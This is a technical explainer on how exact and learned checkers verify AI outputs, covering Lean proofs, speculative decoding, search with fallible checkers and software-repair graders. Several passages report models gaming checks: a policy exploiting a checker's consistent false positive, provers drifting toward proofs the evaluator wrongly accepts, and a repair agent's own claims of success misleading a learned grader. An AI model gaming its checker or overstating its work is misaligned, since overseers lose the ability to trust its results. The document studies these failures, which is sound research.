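A claim about the greatest common divisor of two numbers has a simple proof of this kind. For 84 and 30, a model can answer 6 and supply the multipliers −1 and 3. The verifier confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that (−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide that sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A model that answered 3 could not find integer multipliers that give 3, because every such sum is a multiple of 6.

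Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers correct. With the best training method, it succeeded on 96% of inputs, according to PaperNotes' summary. On the other 4%, its answer may have been right or wrong, but the user would know that the proof had failed.

Retrying is also much safer with a verifier of this kind. Over 100 attempts, the chance of accepting any wrong answer is at most 100 times s, and repeating the verifier's random questioning with new questions can make s as small as needed. Rerunning a learned checker may not help, since a network that wrongly accepts an answer will often accept it again.

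Engineers can apply the same method to checkers themselves. A model checker determines whether a system's design has a required property. *iSMC* (2026) describes one that proves its verdicts interactively to a separate verifier. Even if the model checker has a bug, the verifier has only a small chance of accepting a false verdict.

### An exact test for imitating a larger model

Speculative decoding uses an exact acceptance test to make language models faster. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022), a small draft model proposes several tokens (words or parts of words), and the large target model calculates its own probabilities for all of them in one parallel pass. If the draft model gave a token x probability q(x) and the target model gives it p(x), the system keeps the token with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). At the first rejection,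 it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for the rejected token from a distribution proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

Suppose the draft model proposes "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2, while the target model gives each 0.5. The system keeps a proposed "yes" with probability 0.5/0.8, so an accepted "yes" occurs with probability 0.5. It always keeps a proposed "no", so an accepted "no" occurs with probability 0.2. The system rejects the draft with the remaining probability of 0.3 and always replaces it with "no", which brings the total for "no" to 0.5. In general, if p(x) and q(x) are the target and draft probabilities of a token x, then x comes from an accepted draft with probability min(p(x), q(x)) and from a replacement with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)). These add up to p(x).

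The output distribution stays exact for any draft model, and a poor one only reduces the speed-up. Leviathan and colleagues used this method to make an 11-billion-parameter translation and summarisation model two to three times faster. Even a simple table that predicts each token from the one before it sped up translation by a factor of 1.25. *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025) finds that the speed-up differs consistently between kinds of input, although quality does not suffer.

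Developers could save more time by accepting more drafts, but *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) proves that no method of this type can reject fewer drafts and still reproduce the target model's distribution exactly. The specification also only requires the text to follow the target model's probabilities, so if that model often states something false, the faster system will state it just as often.

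### Where no exact test is available

A useful test must take less computation than producing the answer. Amit and colleagues note that a verifier as powerful as the prover could compute the answer itself. Some properties of an answer are much easier to test than others. A program can quickly confirm that a delivery route visits every address and add up its length, but showing that no shorter route exists can be about as hard as finding the shortest one. An exact test may therefore guarantee that the route is valid but not that it is the shortest.

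*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models rely on hand-written verifiers, and trains neural networks as verifiers instead. This could extend the method to tasks for which nobody knows how to write a verifier, but soundness then depends on what the network has learned.

In theory, interactive proofs cover a wide range of mathematically defined problems, including every yes-or-no question a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory. They are much harder to construct when the answer depends on human judgment or on the contents of the web. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give the example of a long legal contract written by a language model, where a person would have to judge whether each passage is correct. They cite a proof that no efficient interactive proof system can cover all computations that consult an outside source in this way.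 If the result depends on all of the source's answers, the verifier has to check each one.

Chen and colleagues construct proof systems for computations that are *robust*, meaning that the result stays the same if a small fraction of the source's answers change. The verifier can then check a random sample of the answers. For example, if more than 1% were wrong, 459 random checks would find at least one error with 99% probability, regardless of the total number of answers. The full protocol must also prove that the computation asked the right questions and used the answers correctly. They suggest making tasks robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. But a contract that a single bad clause can ruin is not robust, and a sample of its clauses could easily miss the bad one.

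## How search multiplies false acceptances

When no exact test is available, a developer can generate many candidate answers and let a learned checker choose among them. Generating more candidates raises the chance of finding a correct answer, but also the chance that the checker accepts a wrong one. On hard problems nearly all the candidates are wrong, so most of the answers a checker accepts can be wrong even if its error rates are low.

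### The chance that an accepted answer is correct

Suppose a model, the generator, answers a problem correctly with probability p. The checker accepts a share τ of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, so f is its false-positive rate. A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability τp, and both wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The chance that an accepted candidate is correct, called *precision*, is therefore

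τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

A checker with τ = 0.95 and f = 0.05 accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the generator is right half the time (p = 0.5), 95% of accepted answers are correct. If it is right 1% of the time (p = 0.01), 10,000 candidates include about 100 correct answers and 9,900 wrong ones. The checker accepts about 95 of the correct answers and 495 of the wrong ones, so only 16% of accepted answers are correct. At p = 0.001, about 2% are correct. If f were 0, all accepted answers would be correct at any p above zero.

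The checker is no worse on the harder problems in this example. Its acceptance always multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by τ/f, which is 19 here. That turns even odds into 19 to 1, but odds of 1 to 999 into only about 1 to 53. The false acceptance rate f would have to fall to about 1 in 20,000 to restore 95% precision at p = 0.001. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing the checker on about 60,000 wrong answers and having it reject every one.

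Real checkers can also get worse on hard problems. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 14 open models and GPT-4o judge one another's answers. On harder problems, the models accepted a smaller share of the correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. The models often worked out their own answers for comparison, and these were more often wrong on hard problems. A lower τ reduces precision further, but most of the fall in the example above comes from p.

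### Why more samples stop helping

Let the generator try up to N times, and return the first answer that the checker accepts. Write s = τp + f(1 − p) for the chance that the checker accepts any one candidate. The first accepted answer is correct with probability τp/s, whichever attempt it comes from. The chance of returning a correct answer within N attempts is therefore

(τp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

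The first factor is the precision, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one of the N samples, which approaches 1 as N grows. Their product therefore cannot exceed the precision, however many samples are drawn.

With the same checker and p = 0.01, a single attempt returns a correct answer 1% of the time, a wrong one 5% of the time and nothing 94% of the time. With 100 attempts, the system returns a correct answer 16% of the time and a wrong one 84% of the time. Increasing the number of attempts to 1,000 barely changes these rates. If f were zero, 100 attempts would give a correct answer 61% of the time and never a wrong one, and 1,000 attempts would almost always succeed.

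*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses the term *verifier gain* for the improvement that unlimited resampling brings over the generator alone. In the running example, this gain falls from 45 percentage points at p = 0.5 to 15 points at p = 0.01 and less than 2 points at p = 0.001, so search helps least on the hard problems where people most need it.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) is an early description of the ceiling that false acceptances put on search. For short programming tasks from HumanEval and MBPP, the researchers used the benchmarks' original tests as the checker and measured correctness with much larger test suites. Some weaker models, even with unlimited attempts, would have produced a correct program less often than GPT-4o did in one attempt, because too many of the programs that passed were wrong. Test suites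 are exact checkers, so these false acceptances came from a specification gap, which limits search in the same way as a learned checker's errors.

Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to wrong programs. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even ignoring compute use. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

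In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the same formula for a system that picks at random among accepted candidates, and shows when false positives hardly matter. The probability that the checker accepts at least one wrong candidate in N attempts is at most Nf, so false positives reduce the chance of returning a correct answer by at most Nf, compared with a checker that has the same τ and no false positives. With f = 0.0001 and 100 attempts, the reduction is at most one percentage point.

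With a small budget, the system finds a correct answer about as often as it would with a perfect checker. But the bound doesn't indicate how reliable the returned answers are. With one attempt, p = 0.001 and f = 0.05, false positives don't reduce the chance of finding a correct answer, yet 98% of the accepted answers are wrong.

A strict checker can lower the success rate when attempts are few. Iyengar analysed an AI agent's attempts to fix 492 software bugs, with a language model rating each repair from 0 to 1. With one attempt per bug, discarding repairs rated below 0.5 cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent had no second attempt to replace a wrongly rejected repair. A planner that fits the success formula to a small labelled sample chose no checker for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

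### Answers that pass only after many attempts

Problems differ in difficulty, and a long search spends most of its attempts on the hard ones. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 27% of 128 competition mathematics problems on an average attempt. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve at least 95% of them. At the measured solve rates, ten attempts would solve only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

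Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model based on figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program on each attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong. If the tests reject the first program, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. The share of passing programs that are wrong therefore rises to 42% on the second attempt and, if that fails too, to 58% on the third. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good on average.

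Rao, Yu and colleagues measured this trend in mathematics in *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026). The model Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions to each problem, and an automatic check compared the final answers with a key. Three mathematicians reviewed 100 passing solutions from each of three groups, defined by how many attempts the model needed for its first pass, without knowing which group a solution came from. They judged 28% to be false positives when the first pass came within two attempts, 35% when it came on the third or fourth, and 49% when it came on the fifth to eighth. Chance could explain the difference between the first two groups, but is unlikely to explain the difference between the first and the last.

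The automatic check covered only final answers, so a solution could pass with a right answer and faulty reasoning. These rates depend on counting such solutions as errors, which a user who wants only the answer might not do. Two language models also reviewed 1,000 passing solutions from each group. The false-positive rates they reported rose in the same order, but one model found about half as many false positives as the mathematicians did, and the other about a quarter.

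Rao and colleagues explain the trend with Bayes' rule. A late first pass is evidence that p is low, and precision is lower when p is lower. They prove that if every value of p is equally likely beforehand and f is fixed, the expected risk of a false positive rises with each extra attempt before the first pass. They were concerned about training data, because developers often train models on solutions that pass a check. A larger search adds solutions for exactly those problems where a passing solution is least likely to be correct.

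### Choosing the highest-scored candidate

Many systems generate all N candidates and return the one with the highest score, rather than stopping at the first accepted answer. Iyengar shows that, as N grows, the result depends only on the share of the very highest-scored candidates that are correct, which may be higher or lower than the share among all accepted candidates.

Suppose a learned checker gives each candidate one of three scores. One candidate in 1,000 gets the top score, and all of these are wrong answers that trigger a flaw in the checker. Another 20% get the middle score, and 90% of them are correct. The rest get the low score, and 10% of them are correct. Returning the highest-scored candidate, with ties broken at random, gives a correct answer 26% of the time with one candidate and 87% with 30. Accuracy then falls to 33% with 1,000 candidates and less than 1% with 5,000, because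 the search is increasingly likely to find a wrong answer that gets the top score.

Accepting the first candidate with at least a middle score would level off at about 90% correct. If the rare top-scored candidates were all correct instead, choosing the highest score would approach 100%, while accepting the first to pass would stay near 90%. Choosing the highest score therefore gains more from reliable scoring and loses more from a rare flaw in it, but the average error rate is nearly the same in both cases.

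The measured results are also mixed. Iyengar used answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scored by Weaver, which combines many weak checkers. On the competition problems in MATH-500, the highest-scored answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the number of candidates, compared with about 81% when language-model judges accepted or rejected each answer. On the science questions in GPQA, the highest-scored answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge's verdict.

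Majority voting returns the generator's most common answer without using a separate checker. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that the accuracy of voting cannot exceed the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the 128 competition problems, voting accuracy stayed near 43%, although the samples included a correct answer for 98% of the problems.

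### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

A better generator raises p, which improves precision, but it may also raise f. Zhou and colleagues compared generators on problems that every generator had gotten wrong at least once. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the checker, rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false-positive rate f was 0.32 for the weaker generator and 0.83 for the stronger one. If each generator solved a problem half the time, at most 76% of accepted solutions would be correct with the weaker generator and at most 55% with the stronger one.

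The weaker generators' solutions more often contained obvious faults, such as contradicting themselves. Strong generators tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. A stronger checker didn't always help. On hard mathematics problems, checkers' accuracy, averaged equally over correct and wrong solutions, levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. These models are well behind those of late 2026, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the difference between weaker and stronger generators still matters to a developer who upgrades the generator and keeps the old checker.

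The same thing happens with fixed tests. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of weaker models' passing programs are wrong. Both findings can hold because that share also depends on p. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. At the false-positive rates Iyengar found, 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, against 3% of the strong model's.

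Developers can partly correct the effect in checkers that give scores by resetting the passing threshold for each generator. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. With a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of 19 learned checkers. With thresholds set so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, this was true for only 9, which is what chance would give. But resetting a threshold requires labelled answers from the new generator, and a pass/fail test suite has no threshold.

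### Stacking several checkers

An obvious remedy is to require several learned checkers to accept an answer. If their errors are independent, k checkers all accept a wrong answer with probability fᵏ and a correct one with probability τᵏ. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are then

(p / (1 − p)) × (τ/f)ᵏ.

Each checker in the running example multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is correct by 19. At p = 0.001, using four checkers instead of one would raise precision from 2% to over 99%, but together the four would reject about 19% of correct answers.

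Now suppose 1% of wrong answers pass every checker. Each checker still has an overall false-positive rate of 5%, and the checkers err independently on the other wrong answers.

| Checkers that must all accept | Precision if all errors are independent | Precision if 1% of wrong answers fool every checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 26.5% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 87.3% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 7.5% |

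If a share b of wrong answers passes every checker, precision cannot exceed p / (p + b(1 − p)), which is about 9% here. Precision falls after the third checker because each new one rejects another 5% of the correct answers but almost none of the remaining wrong ones. Measuring each checker separately would not reveal the problem, since both columns start from the same error rates.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) studies the more general case in which some wrong answers are more convincing than others. The wrong answers that pass the first check are mostly the convincing ones, so the second check catches a smaller share of them. In one calculation, half the candidates are correct, each check accepts every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 95.3% of accepted answers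 are correct, compared with 99.8% if the errors were independent. After ten checks, assuming independence underestimates the number of wrong answers accepted by a factor of about 3,000.

If correct answers also differ in how readily they pass, extra checks can do more harm. In another of Han's calculations, precision peaks at 79% with five checks and falls to 62% with twenty. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, where five verdicts per wrong answer were barely enough to distinguish errors that a checker always accepts from errors that it accepts 97% of the time. With enough checks, precision would approach 100% if the checker accepted those errors 97% of the time, but would be limited to 91% if it always accepted them. Developers may therefore have trouble finding out the maximum precision their own checks can reach.

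Real checkers do share blind spots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli estimates their number of effective votes as

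k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391 this gives 2.18, and no number of similar judges would bring it above about 2.6. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may reflect ambiguous sentences. But a separate test, in which the models chose the better of two responses, also gave about two effective votes.

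In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors. Adding more tests from the same source may not help either. *Verification Trap* (2026) studies coding tasks with a false premise, in which a model writes tests to choose among 64 candidate programs. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 made almost no difference on one benchmark and only a small difference on another, because the same misunderstanding also affected the tests.

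Taking a majority vote among judges, rather than requiring unanimity, has mixed results. Iyengar proves that a majority vote lowers precision on a problem if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, and a majority vote over nine verdicts lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems. On GPQA, where the judges' errors overlapped less, using nine verdicts instead of one raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points when the generator supplied 64 candidates.

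Han recommends adding a different kind of check, such as running a program or consulting an outside source, once the existing checks' errors are strongly correlated. The average correlation doesn't always show whether such a check is worth adding. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that the benefit may be concentrated in the few cases where the other judges are almost evenly split and one more vote can change the outcome.

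## Predicting the verdicts of proof checkers and test suites

Researchers can measure precisely how well a network predicts an exact checker's verdicts by running the checker and counting the network's errors. The most detailed measurements so far are for Lean proofs and software repairs. In both cases, predictors far too unreliable to certify anything have helped choose among candidates and train models.

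### Predicting Lean's verdicts

Milikic and colleagues built a learned evaluator that cut the time to score 1,024 proofs from 420 seconds to 90. They trained it on 4.84 million Lean programs, using theorems and proofs from public collections and further attempts written by a language model. They ran Lean on all of the programs, and it accepted 44.8%.

The smallest of the three trained models, ModernBERT, has 395 million parameters and gives each program a validity score. A "one-token" classifier with 8 billion parameters answers "true" or "false", and its probability of "true" is the score. The third, the *feedback model*, has 4 billion parameters and works more like a simulator of Lean. It copies out the program and inserts the error messages and *goal states* that it predicts Lean would produce. A goal state lists the current assumptions and what remains to be proved. If the feedback model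 predicts an error, or its copy breaks off before the end of the program, the verdict is "invalid".

In one example, a prover had to show that x = 5, given that 3/2/3 = x/10 for a real number x. Its first step was to prove that 3/2/3 = 1/2, and its second was to substitute this into the assumption. But the first step did not specify the type of its numbers, so Lean read them as natural numbers, for which division rounds down and both sides are 0. The resulting equation was true, but it could not be substituted into the assumption, which was about real numbers. The feedback model correctly predicted that the substitution would fail.

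The researchers combined the two larger models into a two-stage evaluator. The one-token classifier rejects every program it scores below 0.5, and the feedback model accepts or rejects the rest. They tested the evaluator on 68,932 candidate proofs from three public provers. Lean accepts 40.8% of these proofs. The two-stage evaluator was right on 87.8% of the full set, compared with 85.1% for the feedback model alone and 75.2% for the one-token classifier. Tuning the classifier's threshold on separate data raised its accuracy to 83.1%.

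ModernBERT classified only 58.6% of the candidate proofs correctly, slightly worse than the 59.2% it would have scored by rejecting them all. Yet it scored a randomly chosen valid proof higher than a randomly chosen invalid one 86% of the time. Its scores ranked the candidates usefully, but 0.5 was the wrong threshold.

The two-stage evaluator accepted 97.4% of the valid proofs. Together with its accuracy, this implies a false-positive rate of about 19%, so about 22% of the proofs it accepted were invalid. On ProofNet, the part of the benchmark drawn from undergraduate mathematics, 9% of the candidates were valid. At the same error rates, about two-thirds of the ProofNet proofs it accepted would be invalid.

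On one graphics processor, the evaluator handled 3.5 candidates per second, 4.2 times the rate of the researchers' 64 Lean workers. Much of this speed came from speculative decoding, which made the feedback model three times faster. Most of that model's output repeats the input program, so a draft copied from the input is usually right. Laboratories that can run Lean on many more processors would gain less. Training the three models took about 740 GPU-hours, and each later training run of a prover saved about 130, so it would take about six runs to make up for the training time, not counting data collection.

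The evaluators predict the verdicts of a Lean version released in January 2025. That version and an older one gave different verdicts on 1.1% of 23,092 programs. The researchers would have to relabel the data to follow a new release exactly. The evaluators also don't receive the theorem the prover was supposed to prove, so they cannot detect a valid proof of the wrong statement. A separate program has to compare the proved statement with the intended theorem.

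### Why invalid proofs are harder to predict

To study the feedback model's errors, Milikic and colleagues compared its predictions with Lean's output on 1,002 valid and 1,002 invalid programs. They scored the match between the two sets of inserted comments from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.97 for valid programs and 0.62 for invalid ones. The model accepted 260 of the invalid programs and predicted an error in 714. The other 28 counted as invalid because the model's output reached the length limit.

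The researchers suggest that errors are hard to predict because there are many kinds and each is rare. A shortage of invalid examples is an unlikely explanation, since more than half of the training programs were invalid. Invalid proofs are also harder to judge than valid ones. Every tactic in a valid proof works, so a model that always assumes success will predict the verdict correctly, but in an invalid proof it has to find the exact place where something goes wrong, and the cause may be a detail that doesn't appear in the program.

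For example, one candidate proof was meant to show that an element x of a group has the same order as g⁻¹xg. It cited a theorem called `orderOf_conj`, a natural name for this fact, but Lean reported that no such theorem existed. The feedback model treated the theorem as if it had applied and declared the proof valid. Lean looks the name up, but the model can only estimate whether it is likely to exist. After missing an error, the model often describes later steps that Lean would never reach. On invalid programs, it inserted 1.53 times as many comments as Lean's output contained.

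The errors are therefore mostly false positives, the more harmful kind. On 23,489 attempts saved from a prover's training, requiring the one-token classifier to agree cut the false-positive rate from 22.8% to 11.6%, but it also lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 89.9% to 85.1%.

### Training a prover on mixed rewards

Milikic and colleagues then used the evaluators to train a prover with 8 billion parameters. At each training step the prover wrote eight proofs for each of 128 problems, and Lean and the two-stage evaluator started on the batch at the same time. When the evaluator finished, after about 90 seconds, Lean had checked about 43% of the proofs. They kept Lean's verdicts on those proofs, cancelled the remaining checks and used the evaluator's predictions instead. This shortened a training step from about 1,050 seconds to 720, or by 31%.

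They compared this hybrid reward with several alternatives, including one that simply gave Lean less time. The table shows the share of 488 competition-style problems that each trained prover solved in one attempt and within 32 attempts. Lean checked all the final proofs.

| Source of reward in training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 32 attempts | Evaluator's false-positive rate, step 25 to step 250 |
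|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 53.8% | 72.8% | |
| Lean, 60-second limit per proof | 62.4% | 71.3% | |
| Lean, 13-second limit per proof | 59.8% | 69.7% | |
| Lean and the two-stage evaluator | 62.2% | 72.4% | 17.8% to 28.9% |
| Lean and the one-token classifier | 57.6% | 70.3% | 37.0% to 74.1% |
| Lean and ModernBERT | 48.4% | 63.1% | 87.6% to 99.6% |
| The two-stage evaluator without Lean | 59.0% | 70.7% | not reported |

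With the two-stage evaluator, the prover did about as well as with Lean alone, and a second run with a different random seed gave similar results (62.7% and 72.1%). Limiting Lean checks to 13 seconds made training steps equally short but the prover worse, so the benefit of the predictions went beyond shorter steps. This may be partly because valid proofs that take long to check earn no reward under a short limit. The evaluator recognised 80% of the valid proofs whose checks had run past the 60-second limit.

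All three evaluators became less reliable as the prover changed. ModernBERT soon accepted nearly every invalid proof, so its predictions no longer helped the prover distinguish better proofs from worse ones. The reported error rates imply that valid proofs fell from about half of that prover's attempts at step 25 to less than a third at step 125. After training, the prover was worse than the starting model. The two-stage evaluator's false-positive rate rose by eight percentage points in the first 100 steps and by only three in the next 125. But the table's prover scores come from about step 170, and the researchers did not report how the provers performed after the later decline.

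Lean's verdicts contributed to the result, since the two-stage evaluator alone gave a score 3.2 percentage points lower than the hybrid. The prover cannot predict which attempts Lean will finish checking in time, so a trick that fools the evaluator earns a reward only some of the time. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy learned to exploit a checker's consistent false positive but not one that occurred only half the time. There is no sign that the prover avoided Lean's verdicts by writing proofs that take a long time to check. With the two-stage evaluator, the share of attempts that Lean finished in time was still about 43% at step 250.

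Partial checking alone was not enough, however. The one-token classifier's false-positive rate still doubled, even though Lean also settled about 40% of the attempts in that run. The hybrid seems to have needed both a fairly accurate predictor and frequent verdicts from Lean. Apart from the repeated hybrid run, each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

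The final Lean check ensured that the 62.2% counted only proofs that Lean accepts, though it did not improve the prover. If the two-stage evaluator had also graded the final proofs, its false positives could have raised the reported score without the prover solving any more problems.

### Scoring software repairs without running them

For software, learned checkers often choose among several repairs of the same bug. An AI agent that repairs software produces both a set of changes to the code and a log of its reasoning, commands and results. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters to read the bug report, the log and the changes, and then answer "yes" or "no" to whether the repair is correct. The score is

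P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

where the probabilities are those the model gives to each answer. The system scores every repair and returns the one with the highest score.

They compared the learned score with running tests. The benchmark's own tests determine whether a repair counts as correct, so a system cannot use them to choose among attempts. Instead, a second agent wrote new tests for each bug, and the system also ran the project's existing tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent's first attempt fixed 34.4% of the bugs. Choosing among 26 attempts raised this to 43.7% with tests and 42.8% with the learned score. Choosing a correct repair whenever there was one would have raised it to 64.4%.

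For most bugs, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests distinguished the best correct repairs from the best incorrect ones. Many tests did not reproduce the bug, and others failed even on the correct fix. For a few bugs, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed an incorrect repair and failed a correct one.

The learned checker relied partly on what the agent had written about its own work. In one case it accepted an incorrect repair, giving the most weight to the agent's statements that the fix worked and that it had handled edge cases. The logs also contained useful evidence. When the researchers trained a checker to read only the code changes, the share of bugs fixed fell from 42.8% to 37.6%.

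*SWE-RM*, a larger learned checker by Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), uses the same scoring formula. It was trained on about 100,000 logs, compared with 5,700 for the R2E-Gym checker, and can read logs eight times as long. A checker limited to the shorter length could score only 12.5% of one agent's logs. With about 20,000 or more training examples, the checker's choices generally improved as the number of candidates grew. With fewer than 5,000, they sometimes got worse, as can happen when a rare wrong answer gets a very high score.

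In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) replaced the yes-or-no question with a checklist. An agent explores the project and writes criteria for a good repair, such as which behaviour should change and which files need editing. A language model then grades each repair against the list without seeing the repairing agent's log, so that agent's claims of success cannot influence the grade.

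The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified bugs fixed in these experiments. Each row should be read separately, because the agents differ.

| Experiment | One attempt | Chosen with generated tests | Chosen with learned score | Chosen with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, 26 attempts | 34.4% | 43.7% | 42.8% | 51.0% |
| Shum and colleagues, weaker agent, 32 attempts | 51.6% | 54.6% | 62.0% | not reported |
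| Shum and colleagues, stronger agent, 32 attempts | 67.0% | 67.6% | 74.6% | not reported |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, 16 attempts | 39.6% | 49.0% | 54.2% | not reported |

The newer learned checkers were better at choosing repairs than generated tests were. In every row, well-written tests are used to determine which repairs count as correct, so this result does not mean that the learned checkers are better than well-written tests.

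Jain and colleagues combined the two methods by keeping only the repairs with the highest learned scores, then ranking those by how many tests they passed, with the learned score breaking ties. The combination fixed 51.0% of the bugs, over seven percentage points more than either method alone. Without the first step it fixed 49.8%, probably because toxic tests could then promote repairs that the learned checker would have discarded. Combining the learned score with only the projects' existing tests fixed 47.4%, so the generated tests helped despite their faults.

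### Why calibration matters in training

A checker that chooses well among candidates can still be a bad source of reward. Shum and colleagues compared two learned checkers that improved an agent's results by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points when used to choose the best repair. When used as the reward in training, the first produced steady improvement, but the second made training collapse.

Choosing the best candidate depends only on which score is highest, but training also depends on the sizes of the scores. In a common method, the policy makes several attempts at a problem, and training makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Suppose only the first of three attempts is correct, and two checkers both give it the highest score, so it would be chosen with either checker. If the first checker scores the attempts 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1,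 the average is 0.4 and training reinforces only the correct attempt. If the second checker scores them 0.9, 0.89 and 0.1, the average is 0.63 and training also reinforces the second attempt, which is wrong.

A score is *calibrated* if it matches the probability of being correct, so that 70% of the repairs with a score of 0.7 are correct. Shum and colleagues argue that calibration makes training on the score equivalent, on average, to training on the truth. They compare the two expected updates to the policy,

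E[r(τ) ∇log π(τ)]  and  E[c(τ) ∇log π(τ)].

Here τ is an attempt, r(τ) is its score, and c(τ) is 1 if the attempt is correct and 0 if not. ∇log π(τ) is the change to the policy's weights that makes the attempt more likely.

Calibration alone does not make a learned checker equivalent to an exact one. If 30% of repairs are correct, a checker that scores every repair 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, but every attempt then earns the same reward, so the policy learns nothing. The scores also have to separate correct repairs from incorrect ones. A standard measure of this is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct repair scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

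The checker that made training collapse had an AUC lower by 0.095 and an average calibration error about three times as large. Its training examples also came from different agents and included a larger share of incorrect repairs. The experiment shows that a checker can make good choices and still provide a poor reward, but with so many differences between the checkers, it cannot isolate the effect of calibration.

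Shum and colleagues also combined the learned score with real tests as a training reward. A repair that passes the tests earns 1 plus its score, a finished repair that fails earns only its score, and an unfinished attempt earns its score minus 0.5. Because the score lies between 0 and 1, a failing repair never earns more than a passing one, and the score only serves to rank repairs with the same test result.

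When the reward combined tests with the learned score, the trained agent fixed 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified bugs, compared with 51.8% when training used tests alone. Training on tests alone improved the agent more slowly at first and soon levelled off, while training on the learned score alone started faster but converged less well later. On four other benchmarks, training on the learned score alone gave about the same results as training on tests alone, and the combination did better by one to three percentage points. Training with a poorly calibrated checker, which had been trained on only 5,000 examples, gave scores between half and two-thirds of those from training on tests.

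### Reading the code more closely

Other learned checkers explore the project's code before judging a repair. *Dockerless*, by Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), writes two to four questions about a repair, sends agents to search the code for answers, and then scores the repair. Its AUC was 0.81 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.76 for the best general-purpose language model tested and 0.67 for the best of four earlier trained checkers. One of those four scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

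An agent trained on Dockerless's scores fixed 62.0% of the bugs, compared with 62.4% for one trained on real test results. This is weaker evidence than the similar figures for Lean, because the agent already fixed 60.6% before this stage of training. Even real tests added less than two percentage points, a difference that chance alone could produce on 500 bugs. Dockerless also needs the developers' own fix for comparison, which is available for the old bugs used in training but not for a bug that nobody has fixed.

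The same limit applies to the learned test runner of Sun and colleagues. It reads the real tests and a correct repair before it predicts a test report, and someone with a new bug would have neither the repair nor the tests written for that bug. Training their agent on the runner's verdicts raised the agent's success rate from 52.0% to 55.0%, and using the runner to choose among eight attempts gave 68.2%.

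Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, asked language models to judge, by reading the code without running the tests, whether two repairs would give the same test results. The model had to fill in a template by stating what each repair changes, tracing each test through the code and drawing a conclusion. On 170 deliberately difficult pairs, the template raised accuracy from 78% to 89%. On 200 ordinary comparisons between an agent's repair and the correct one, accuracy reached 93%.

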